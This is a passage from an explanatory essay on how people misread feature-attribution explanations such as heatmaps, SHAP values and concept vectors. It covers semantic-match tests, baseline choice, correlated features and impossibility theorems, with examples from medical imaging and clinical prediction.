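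Readers supply concepts, as the CheXNet captions show, and researchers still do this when they interpret their own models. *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in brain scans, presents heatmaps for six scans. Where the network was right and the heatmap highlighted visible damage, the paper concludes that the damage drove the decision. Where the network raised a false alarm and the heatmap highlighted healthy tissue, it concludes that the network mistook normal variation for a stroke. Both conclusions may be true, but the heatmaps showed only locations. The rest of each conclusion came from knowing what was on the scan and whether the network had been right.

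Sometimes people have no intuition about what an explanation means. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians looked at heatmaps for a model that infers a patient's sex from a heart trace. They could not name any clinically meaningful waveform that the model consistently reacted to. Doctors do not know how to tell sex from a heart trace, so they had no expectation to project onto the heatmaps. The premise that intuition supplies a meaning is safest when readers already know what a good answer should look like, but that is also when a false reading is hardest to notice.

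The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which relies on "dog's head" being a general term, so anyone who uses it makes a commitment about other photographs. If the same heatmap can arise without a head, something else can cause it. If heads often fail to produce such a heatmap, the network is not responding to heads as such. But I think this second condition is too strict for a claim about one photograph.

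A network might use the head in one photograph and the paws in another, where the head is in shadow. This kind of failure is stronger evidence against the claim that the network detects heads than against the claim that it used the head in the first photograph.

The fourth premise has the best support. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) examines one classifier for pointy noses and another for big noses. Integrated gradients and two other methods highlight the nose for both, although the two classifiers are inversely related. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show three faces that a network assigned to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+. The heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes in all three. Their method, which separates the contributions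 of the network's internal channels, points to large irises and round eyes for the child and to heavy wrinkles for the oldest person.

These cases show that a reading can be wrong, and they leave open how often it is. CheXNet may well respond to pneumonia.

### The dog's tail test

To find out whether a reading is right, Cinà and colleagues propose writing it down as a translation hypothesis, θ, and asking two questions about an explanation e:

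- Is every input-output pair that generates an explanation similar to e also an example in which θ is the case?
- Does every input-output pair in which θ is the case generate an explanation similar to e?

Suppose a developer has built a classifier for photographs of animals. It labels one photograph "dog", and the heatmap seems to highlight the tail, so θ is that the explanation highlights the animal's tail. The developer first collects photographs with similar explanations and checks whether those highlight tails too. If some highlight leads and garden hoses, the model responds to something broader than tails, perhaps to any thin curved shape. Next the developer collects photographs of animals with tails and checks whether their explanations resemble the original explanation, e. If only bushy tails produce such explanations, the model responds to something narrower. A panther with its tail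 highlighted also counts in favour of θ, even though its label isn't "dog", because a model can use one feature for several labels.

Ordinary reviews of heatmaps check only part of semantic match. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95% corresponded fully or partly with the expected abnormality. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. Some misclassified X-rays, which the review left out, may have had heat in the same places with no abnormality there. The paper advises readers to treat the heatmaps as coarse localisation.

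In the test as first published, θ describes what the explanation highlights, but the second set of photographs consists of animals that *have* tails, and a model can ignore a visible tail. Cinà and colleagues fix this mismatch in their follow-up on confirmation bias by writing θ as "if A, then B", where A selects the inputs and B describes the expected explanation. For a model that rates road scenes as safe or dangerous, A might be that the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the crossing.

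"Similar" also needs a definition. Two heatmaps that each highlight a tail may share no bright pixels if one dog faces left and the other right. The follow-up therefore compares only what matters to the hypothesis, such as the share of attribution inside the box, and turns the two questions into numerical scores. But using the box makes B a claim about location, so a model can pass by responding to fur or edges inside the box without responding to the shape of a tail.

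### Objections

A defender of heatmaps can reply that they are meant to show only location. Achtibat and colleagues describe them as showing where the important information is but not what it is, and Rudin grants that they can help find which parts of an image a classifier does not use. On this view, the husky heatmap is fine, and the mistake lies entirely with the person who interpreted the highlighted location as the concept "a dog's face".

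This is a reasonable defence, but people can also be wrong to read a map as showing which part of the image the model used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built an image classifier and permanently cut the connections from the bottom of the image, so that nothing in the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels could affect the output. The classifier still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images. They then gave it 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom.

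Grad-CAM highlighted the bottom animal as well. On a scale where 0% means no heat in the unused strip and 100% means all of it, Grad-CAM scored about 22%, and six related methods scored between 18% and 56%. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each internal grid a single weight for its whole area, so a grid that matters because of the upper animal also lights up over the lower one. HiResCAM, which weights every cell separately, scored zero, but it has a different defect. Its heatmap was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was unused.

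Rajpurkar, who had led the work on CheXNet, later led a comparison of how well seven heatmap methods and radiologists identified ten conditions on chest X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that every method did worse than the radiologists. So a reader who claims only that "the model used this area" has a more modest θ, which is easier to test but still needs testing.

Another objection is that the husky and flute heatmaps explain different outputs, so their similarity proves nothing. If the dog is the most detailed thing in the photograph, any slight evidence for a flute may come from the dog too. Cinà and colleagues would find this hard to deny, since they allow a panther's tail and a dog's tail to count as the same feature. Both heatmaps may be accurate, and the network may even have recognised the husky's face. But we can't infer that it did from the husky heatmap, because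 the flute heatmap is equally good and the same inference would be absurd there.

A more serious problem is that the test cannot separate concepts that always occur together. Suppose every photograph with a visible tail also shows the hind legs, and the heat covers the whole rear of the animal. "The model uses the tail" and "the model uses the hind legs" then apply to exactly the same photographs, and both pass. The diagram treats a meaning as a set of situations, so it cannot distinguish two concepts with the same set. How informative a match is therefore depends on the inputs tested. Researchers can add photographs that separate the concepts, such as dogs with docked tails or dogs sitting on their hind legs, or edit the tail out. Zech and colleagues did something comparable when they tested their networks at a third hospital system.

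Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that a match also depends on the user, since people with the relevant background may interpret an explanation correctly when others don't. They recommend identifying the user groups in a hospital and training them. But experts can be more likely to be wrong when their readings are more specific. A radiologist who reads a heatmap as "airspace disease in the right upper lobe" makes a far more specific claim than a patient who reads it as "something in the lung", so the patient is more likely to be right. The same heatmap can match one reading and not the other, so it makes little sense to call a heatmap semantically matched without stating θ.

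Extra information can narrow the possible readings of an explanation, but a person still has to match it to a concept. Achtibat and colleagues show example images of what each internal channel responds to. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, their method indicated that a dotted texture mattered most, although an ordinary heatmap had pointed mainly to the head. The researchers chose names such as "dots" and "red spot" themselves, and say that the names reflect their subjective understanding of the examples.

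Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a full test remained to be developed, and that text and time series need caution because some entries in such data have a meaning only in context. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) repeat the earlier point about images, that someone who recognises a kidney in a highlighted area does not know whether the machine recognised it too.

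Their most important caveat is that a semantic match is worth little if the explanation is unfaithful to the model. An explanation tool could ignore the classifier and use a separate detector to highlight the tail in every photograph that has one, and nothing in the others. "The explanation highlights the tail" would then pass both questions perfectly, but a developer would still know nothing about how the classifier distinguishes dogs from panthers.

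## Features that carry a meaning of their own and features that do not

Despite these problems, Cinà and colleagues don't think people should give up on feature attribution. They think its critics have generalised a problem with images to all data. They consider an attribution much safer to read when each input feature already means something by itself.

A doctor can tell from a systolic blood pressure of 180 that it is very high, whatever the other columns in the patient's record contain. A pixel with a brightness of 180, on a scale from 0 to 255, is light grey, but it could belong to a rib, a dog's fur or a cloudy sky. Cinà and colleagues call single entries low-level features and patterns across several entries high-level features. In a photograph, only high-level features, such as the shape of a dog's head, mean anything to people. Low-level features in a patient's record are also meaningful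 because a clinical protocol or ordinary language defines what each column holds.

Tables also have high-level features. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and eGFR is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter. Certain combinations of the two indicate a stage of kidney damage, but no column holds "kidney damage". A doctor who sees long bars for both may conclude that the model has detected kidney damage, when the model may only add a few points for each column separately. That conclusion needs testing, as does the conclusion that a network has detected a dog because the snout is highlighted.

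The claim therefore covers only single columns, and it is modest even there. If an attribution gives 12 points to systolic blood pressure, those points belong only to systolic blood pressure. Cinà and colleagues stress that this does not depend on how the method arrived at 12 or whether 12 is sensible.

The paper's example is Pacmed Critical, a medical device that Amsterdam University Medical Center was using in 2023 to predict bad outcomes, such as readmission or death, after patients leave intensive care. For each patient, a Dutch-language screen lists the features that contributed most to the risk and uses colour to show whether each one raised or lowered it. A doctor who sees blood pressure at the top of the list can use medical knowledge to assess the prediction. If the blood pressure is worrying, a high risk makes sense. If it is a side effect of medication that the doctor can adjust,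 the risk may be overstated. A heatmap over a scan doesn't give the doctor a starting point for this kind of reasoning. The screen is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't test whether doctors reason this way. Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, the company behind the device.

Text and time series fall in between. The word "excellent" has a meaning by itself, but the contribution of "not" or "it" depends on the surrounding words. A heart rate of 120 at three o'clock is also meaningful by itself, but if it gets a large attribution, the model may have responded either to that value or to a high-level feature, such as the heart rate having doubled in an hour.

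### When a clear label is not enough

Even single columns can mislead. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, so the eGFR and creatinine columns carry much the same information. Suppose a model uses only creatinine, not eGFR, and one patient's creatinine raises the predicted risk 12 points above the average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that either value determines the other.

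SHAP's two ways of averaging over an absent feature now produce different charts. Patients with the same eGFR also have the same creatinine, so if the software averages only over those patients, eGFR alone raises the output by 12 points. Whichever feature is added first gets all 12 points, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 6. If the software instead averages over everyone's creatinine, eGFR gets 0 and creatinine gets 12.

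A doctor could misread either chart, even though all the bars are clearly labeled. The 6 points for eGFR could suggest that the model uses eGFR, which it doesn't. In the other chart, a doctor could take the zero to mean that the model doesn't use kidney function at all, when there is only one of two measures of it that the model doesn't use.

Encoded columns cause a simpler problem. People can't interpret a bar for "sex = 1" unless they know which sex the developer coded as 1. Yes/no columns are worse because people can read them backwards. If "admitted after surgery" is 0 and adds 3 points to the risk score, those points come from the absence of surgery, but a hurried reader will think that surgery raised the risk. Developers also combine measurements into a single feature. The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so a long bar for it could come from a high heart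 rate, low blood pressure or both.

Errors are hardest to spot when a feature has a familiar name. "Systolic blood pressure" may be the latest reading, the lowest of the past day or an average. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, the software may fill the gap with the average of other patients, and the chart will still show a bar for lactate. Doctors tend to order this test when they are worried, so a model could learn that patients with exactly the fill-in value usually do well. The lactate bar would then reflect the doctor's decision not to order the test.

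Documentation would prevent many of these mistakes if it listed the units, the time window and how missing values were handled next to each column. It would not help with the eGFR chart, because a doctor who knows which feature the 6 points belong to still has to know how the software calculated them to understand what they mean.

### Putting the chart into words

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, try to supply the missing documentation automatically. Their software package lets a developer give each column a readable name and a description, state what the model is for, and choose the language and the reader's level of expertise. The package sends this information, the SHAP values and the chart to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes a summary.

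In early trials, GPT sometimes confused the model's average output with its prediction for the individual. For the intensive-care patient at the start, that would mean mixing up 17% and 30%. Dwiyanti and colleagues therefore added definitions of both terms to the prompt.

A subtler problem is that the finished summaries still mix information from the model with GPT-4o's general medical knowledge, and a layperson can't tell which is which. The test case was a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex, trained on data from 608 people. For one patient, the liver enzyme GGT had a SHAP value of +0.20, and the summary explains that the patient's level may point to liver or bile duct problems, possibly due to alcohol. The SHAP value comes from the model, but GPT-4o added the reference to alcohol, as the model had no information about drinking.

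Five laypeople and two doctors rated their agreement with statements such as "the explanation was clear" on a scale from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the SHAP chart alone, 2.64 with an ordinary GPT summary and 3.28 with the contextual one. The doctors, who preferred short texts, averaged 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. The laypeople's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning also rose, from 1.6 to 3.8. Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It had seven participants and did not test their comprehension, so it is evidence only that the text feels clearer.

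### Bigger pieces of an image

If single pixels mean nothing, one remedy is to give the attribution method larger units. Before neural networks could work on raw images, researchers routinely measured features of the images by hand. Cinà and colleagues cite 1993 work by Street, Wolberg and Mangasarian, who turned microscope images of breast tumours into tables of cell nucleus measurements. An attribution to the average radius of the nuclei is as easy to understand as one to blood pressure.

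However, the model can use only what somebody thought to measure. Overlapping columns are also a problem again, because a nucleus with a large radius has a large perimeter and area too.

Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Software outlines them automatically, so no expert is needed, and LIME often uses them as the features it switches on and off in an image. A photograph of 50,000 pixels might have 50 superpixels. Because the software groups pixels by colour, a superpixel may contain half of one object or parts of several, as *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) objects. The paper adds that the choice of units changes the explanation itself and not just its display, because each unit is a player in the Shapley calculation.

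Their own method, from September 2026, uses shapes as features. The software picks a level of grey, finds every connected area that is darker than this level and every one that is at least as bright, and fills in the holes. Repeating this for all levels produces shapes that are either separate or nested, like a pupil inside an eye inside a face. The software drops shapes that largely overlap with others and gives each remaining shape a size class and a geometric name, such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". SHAP switches shapes off by painting them grey. The result can be a heatmap or a sentence reporting that, for example, a large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction.

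That sentence suggests that the network responds to elongation. The calculation doesn't support this, because it doesn't use the names. When SHAP paints over an elongated region, the region's colour and texture disappear too, and any of these could have caused the change in output. To find out whether the shape mattered, a researcher would have to change only the shape. The names can also be wrong. Traffic signs have standard shapes, which makes them easy to check, and the software found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of about 500 photographs.

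Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a study with 43 participants and 976 trials. Participants saw a heatmap and only the part of a photograph that an explanation method had ranked highest. They then chose the object from four names or "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method.

| Method | Correctly named the object | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
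| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT, which uses a tree of image regions | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP, which uses rectangular blocks | 81.6% | Not reported |

The paper calls this forward simulation, but answers were scored against the object in the photograph, not the network's output. A participant who spotted a clock face through the opening would be correct even if the network had classified the object as a plate. The study therefore measured whether the highlighted regions contain enough for a person to recognise the object. Grad-CAM did slightly better than MorphoSHAP on this measure, although participants liked it least. Participants stated their preferences after seeing the full photograph and its correct label, so they were judging how well the heatmap fitted the object.

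Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the network by deleting the highest-ranked units first and recording how fast the class probability fell. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the area under the resulting curve was 0.126 for MorphoSHAP and 0.253 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. This is evidence that the shapes MorphoSHAP ranks highest matter to the output, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because each method deletes its own units, and one step of MorphoSHAP can remove a whole object.

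### Looking for concepts inside the network

Other researchers search for the concept in the network's internal layers without changing the input. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether a network that recognises zebras responds to stripes, for example, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, runs both sets through the network and records one layer's activations, the numbers it produces for each picture.

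A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept activation vector v, a direction that leads from "no stripes" towards "stripes". For a zebra photograph with activations a, let h(a) be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity to stripes is

S = ∇h(a) · v

which is positive if a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. In a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

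S provides evidence that a heatmap can't, because it connects a direction with a human name to the output. But it measures the effect of stripes only if v really stands for stripes. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grassland, v may point partly towards grass. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a review by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), gives an example of how far a network's concepts can be from ours. A network's concept vectors grouped classes by the look of their typical backgrounds, whereas a dictionary groups animals by zoology. Lee and colleagues also warn that a network with concepts of "fluffy" and "ear" doesn't necessarily have one of "fluffy ear". S also fails at flat spots, as gradient saliency maps do.

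Concept bottleneck models are designed to use named concepts. In a model that identifies birds, one part of the network turns a photograph into scores for concepts such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and a second part predicts the species from these scores. The scores are like the columns of a table, so an attribution method can be applied to them. The model must use the scores, because the second part has no other input.

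A score may contain information beyond the concept in its label. In training, the network can learn to encode other information in the scores to improve its accuracy, which is called concept leakage. For example, the score for "black wings" might be 0.91 when there is sea in the background and 0.94 when there are trees. A person would read both as "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference to choose between a seabird and a woodland bird. An attribution to "black wings" would then partly reflect the background. Lee and colleagues list two further difficulties, the cost of labelling training images with concepts and the choice of a set of concepts that is sufficient for the task. Leakage can improve accuracy more when the set is insufficient.

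In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to combine concept vectors with saliency maps without the manual work. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation program then outlines each attribute it finds in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps attributes that the program finds often enough and that cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the average activation for 100 outlined examples minus the average for 100 regions showing other concepts. Using outlined regions instead of whole photographs reduces the grassland problem. The vectors' average similarity to new examples of their concept was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for vectors from whole photographs.

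For a new photograph, ConEx maps where each concept appears and blanks out that region. The concept's weight is the relative fall in the probability p of the class:

w = (p before − p after) / p before

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.80 to 0.60, the beak gets a weight of 0.25.

This step tests the network, but blanking out a yellow beak removes its shape as well as its colour, so a high weight for "yellow beak" doesn't show that yellow mattered. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o proposes concepts that people associate with the class, and the filter favours those that lie on the object. If a network recognises hornbills by the jungle behind them, ConEx is unlikely to include the jungle as a concept. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts close to human ones may reduce the influence of accidental correlations. Such concepts could equally hide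 a network's dependence on these correlations, and finding that dependence is one of the main reasons to explain a network.

Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from which a program can cleanly remove a beak, wings, feet, eyes or a tail. The benchmark compares the attribution of each part with the change in output when that part is missing. ConEx had the highest correctness score of six methods, 0.64. The score is one half plus half the average rank correlation, so ConEx's ranking of the parts agreed only loosely with how much each part affected the network's output, with an average correlation of 0.28.

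The ConEx user study tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, each illustrated with typical examples. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with an earlier method called ACE and 34% with another called MCD. The ConEx concepts were clearly easier to recognise, but participants never had to predict what the network would do. An explanation could include a very recognisable "yellow beak" even if the network did not use beaks to classify the image.

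### How well people name what they see

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can make sense of what a network has learned. They examined six image networks with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using a few active units out of several thousand, in the hope that each unit stands for one thing. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three units that contributed most to the prediction.

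Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it. Some then clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new photograph. Others described in a few words what the unit represented. About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks.

On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a network of similar size trained without labels. Different people's descriptions of the same unit also agreed least for DINOv2. Yet participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5. Across the six networks, confidence was only weakly related to the quality of the descriptions, though six is too few for a reliable correlation.

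Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older kind of test, in which people look at images that activate a unit strongly or weakly and decide which of two new images also activates it. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that carried almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, probably because they could rule out the wrong answer. The first network had ranked as easier to interpret on the older test, but subtracting these baselines reversed the order.

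In this study, the calculation that selected a unit provides the evidence that the network uses it, and the participants only name it. Another model, CLIP, scored each name by how well it fitted the parts of the photographs where the unit was most active. "Wheel" could score well even if the unit responds to any dark circle, because all nine examples happen to show wheels. Ruling that out would require testing the unit on dark circles that are not wheels.

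Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied whether people notice when the examples behind a concept don't quite fit. Thirty-three participants each judged 60 railway scenes that an AI had supposedly classified as dangerous or not. Five image snippets next to each scene represented what the AI had seen in it. If the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, precise snippets showed other people walking on tracks. In other trials, the snippets showed people doing various things on the tracks, which would suggest that the AI had grasped the general idea of a person on the tracks. In still others, they all showed people standing on the tracks, which would suggest that the AI consistently mistook the action.

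Müller expected people to prefer the useful generalisation to the consistent mistake. Asked to rate how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, people gave the generalisation 54.8 and the mistake 56.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave precise snippets 62.8. They gave 39.9 to snippets that showed the right action but with people in varying positions relative to the tracks, and 31.9 to snippets that matched only in something like clothing.

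Participants may not have noticed the actions, which they mentioned in fewer than 40% of their written labels. They may also have thought that good snippets should all look alike, since many complained about variety and hardly anyone praised it. Müller suggests that instructions explaining why generalisation is desirable in an AI might change the result.

The ratings show which errors people penalise, but not what a model uses, because Müller chose all the snippets by hand and there was no AI behind them. Participants reacted strongly to errors about the tracks, which they already considered important, but treated a consistently wrong action no more harshly than a sensible generalisation. If a real system made a consistent mistake about something its users thought minor, they could look at the examples and still approve of the system.

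## What an attribution value does and does not say about the model

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution value even when none of these problems with concepts arises. This can happen when the input has a single, clearly labelled feature, the software has computed its attribution exactly, and the reader knows both facts.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's improvement on a dose x of a drug as f(x) = x(4 − x). The predicted improvement rises from 0 without the drug to 4 at a dose of 2, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 4. With a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients both give a dose of 3 an attribution of +3. The slope at 3 is −2, and raising the dose to 3.5 would lower the predicted improvement from 3 to 1.75, but a doctor might mistake the positive attribution for a reason to raise the dose.

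At a dose of 4, both methods give the dose an attribution of 0, even though the slope there is −4 and cutting the dose to 3 would raise the prediction from 0 to 3. The doctor might wrongly conclude from the 0 that the dose makes no difference.

Neither method is wrong. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model depends on only one feature, a complete method that assigns zero to irrelevant features must assign that feature f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The +3 therefore means the model predicts 3 more at this dose than at none. The doctor instead wanted to know what would happen if the dose changed from its present value.

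The opposite mistake is also possible, because a feature can have a large attribution where the function is nearly flat, which is where the gradient method fails. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, Sarpong and Commey calculate an attribution of 0.993 but a slope of 0.034. They also note that published papers have read an attribution as the change in the prediction when the feature increases by one unit. In the drug example, that reading would give +3 for raising the dose from 3 to 4, but the prediction falls by 3.

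Such readings can affect medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the drug example is not an isolated case. They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a small range around its current value and the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, by applying a rule such as "positive means rising" to the attribution alone.

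Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts "rising" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects "rising" when the output falls. Both are worst cases, so each takes the lowest probability over all the models in question. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects "rising" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The main theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better:

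specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof uses pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. One pair is the drug model x(4 − x) and a second model that rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2.5, then follows 2x − 3 up to x = 3.5. Both output 0 at the baseline and 3 at a dose of 3, so the dose gets an attribution of +3 in both. Around that dose, the first model's output falls as the dose increases, while the second's rises.

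Any rule must treat the two models alike. If it rejects "rising" with probability p when the attribution is +3, its specificity is at most 1 − p because of the second model, and its sensitivity is at most p because of the first.

The same construction works for any local behaviour and any attribution value. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model fixed near the input and change it further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution has the value they want. The argument also covers inputs with many features. The constructed models respond to only one feature, so linearity reduces its attribution to the single-feature case, where completeness determines the value.

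The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the small range around the input, since that is where the models differ. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that have the chosen behaviour inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not. For a linear model, the attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so a user who knows the distance can work out the slope. The sign can still mislead, because a patient with below-average lactate gets a negative attribution for it even when predicted risk rises steadily with lactate.

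The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly summarises it as showing that the two properties are incompatible, but SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, such as a loan. In spurious feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Without further assumptions, SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do better than guessing on either task. The plain gradient, however, is completely reliable for detecting whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

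### Whether the worst case is typical

A single pathological model is enough to make a worst-case score poor, and networks trained on real data may not be pathological. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to answer this objection with a result about averages and a set of experiments.

The result about averages concerns simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. For n = 2, the input x = 1, and a baseline set of inputs whose average is 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for about 30% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for models of this kind.

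The published proposition does not require the baseline to average 0, but it needs this or a similar condition. A single baseline of 0.8 meets the published conditions, yet the signs then differ for only about 2% of models. Even a typical error rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three made up of small images. The networks were ordinary, with average test accuracies of 80% to 100% on the classification tasks. For 20 test examples per network, the researchers moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network on 20 altered copies to see how the output actually changed. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and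 whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. The paper presents these results as curves without summary scores, so it is hard to say exactly how close to guessing each method was.

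The image results are less damaging than the results for tables. Each image feature was a single pixel, and people rarely use a heatmap to find out what would happen if one pixel became 10% brighter. The features in tables are quantities that a person might want to change.

Later theory suggests that how much a reader learns from an attribution depends on what they already know about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) compare the set of models consistent with a prediction to the set consistent with both the prediction and its explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, in a standard mathematical sense, and not merely smaller. SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but are informative about shallow ones. Gradients become informative if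 the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small.

On this account, a developer could make an attribution more useful by disclosing such a property of the model, or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions would probably not satisfy the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

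### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For example, the doctor who wondered what risk the model would predict with a normal lactate level could enter that level and run the model once.

Finding out whether a feature ever matters within a range takes more queries. The user tries random values in the range and declares the model sensitive if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a small region where the output changes. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, then n queries detect a change of size ε within a range of width δ with probability at least

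1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. That is feasible for a small model, but a whole photograph would need far too many queries.

Like SHAP, querying the model can also involve unrealistic inputs. A patient with normal lactate whose other measurements all still indicate shock may not exist, and the model's output for such a patient may mean little.

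### The choice of baseline

The drug's attribution of +3 also depends on the baseline, which here is no drug. Other baselines are reasonable, and a hospital might prefer to compare each patient's dose with the usual dose.

| Dose | Baseline | Attribution | Slope at the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The first three rows describe the same model and patient. An attribution of −1 would lead the doctor to the right decision here, but only by luck, because with a baseline of 1, the dose would have seemed irrelevant.

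The effect is just as large in real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average baseline could change the sign of most features' attributions. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than an all-zero baseline. They add that nobody could have predicted this without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

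Sarpong and Commey find it acceptable for different baselines to give different attributions. They blame researchers who do not report their baseline or who present one attribution as the only correct one. This is fair to the method, but the charts doctors see rarely include the baseline.

### Correlated features

Conditional SHAP averages over an absent feature using only patients with matching known values, while interventional SHAP uses all patients, so the two methods split the 12 points for eGFR and creatinine differently. Conditional values reflect how much a measurement reveals about the model's output, even if the model gets that information from another column. Interventional values reflect what the model's formula responds to.

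Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Janzing and colleagues that interventional and conditional attribution values can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. They recommend using the interventional value by default for tabular data, and also discussing the conditional value when two columns are linked by their definitions, as eGFR and creatinine are.

Someone can manipulate the interventional version's explanations because it runs the model on improbable combinations of values. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against improbable ones. LIME and Kernel SHAP query many improbable inputs, so their explanations make the model look unbiased.

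Correlation also makes it risky to generalise from one model to the data. Caraker and colleagues consider a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two features are closely related, retraining the model with a different random seed may give equally good predictions but swap their places in the SHAP ranking. Caraker and colleagues found such unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

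A computer-checked proof also shows that if two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders, any ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked. Averaging SHAP values over 25 models does this in effect, and reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. These rankings describe a model's overall behaviour, but the same problem applies to explanations of single predictions. A lender that says "income was the main reason" may be right about its current model but wrong about the next one it trains on the same data.

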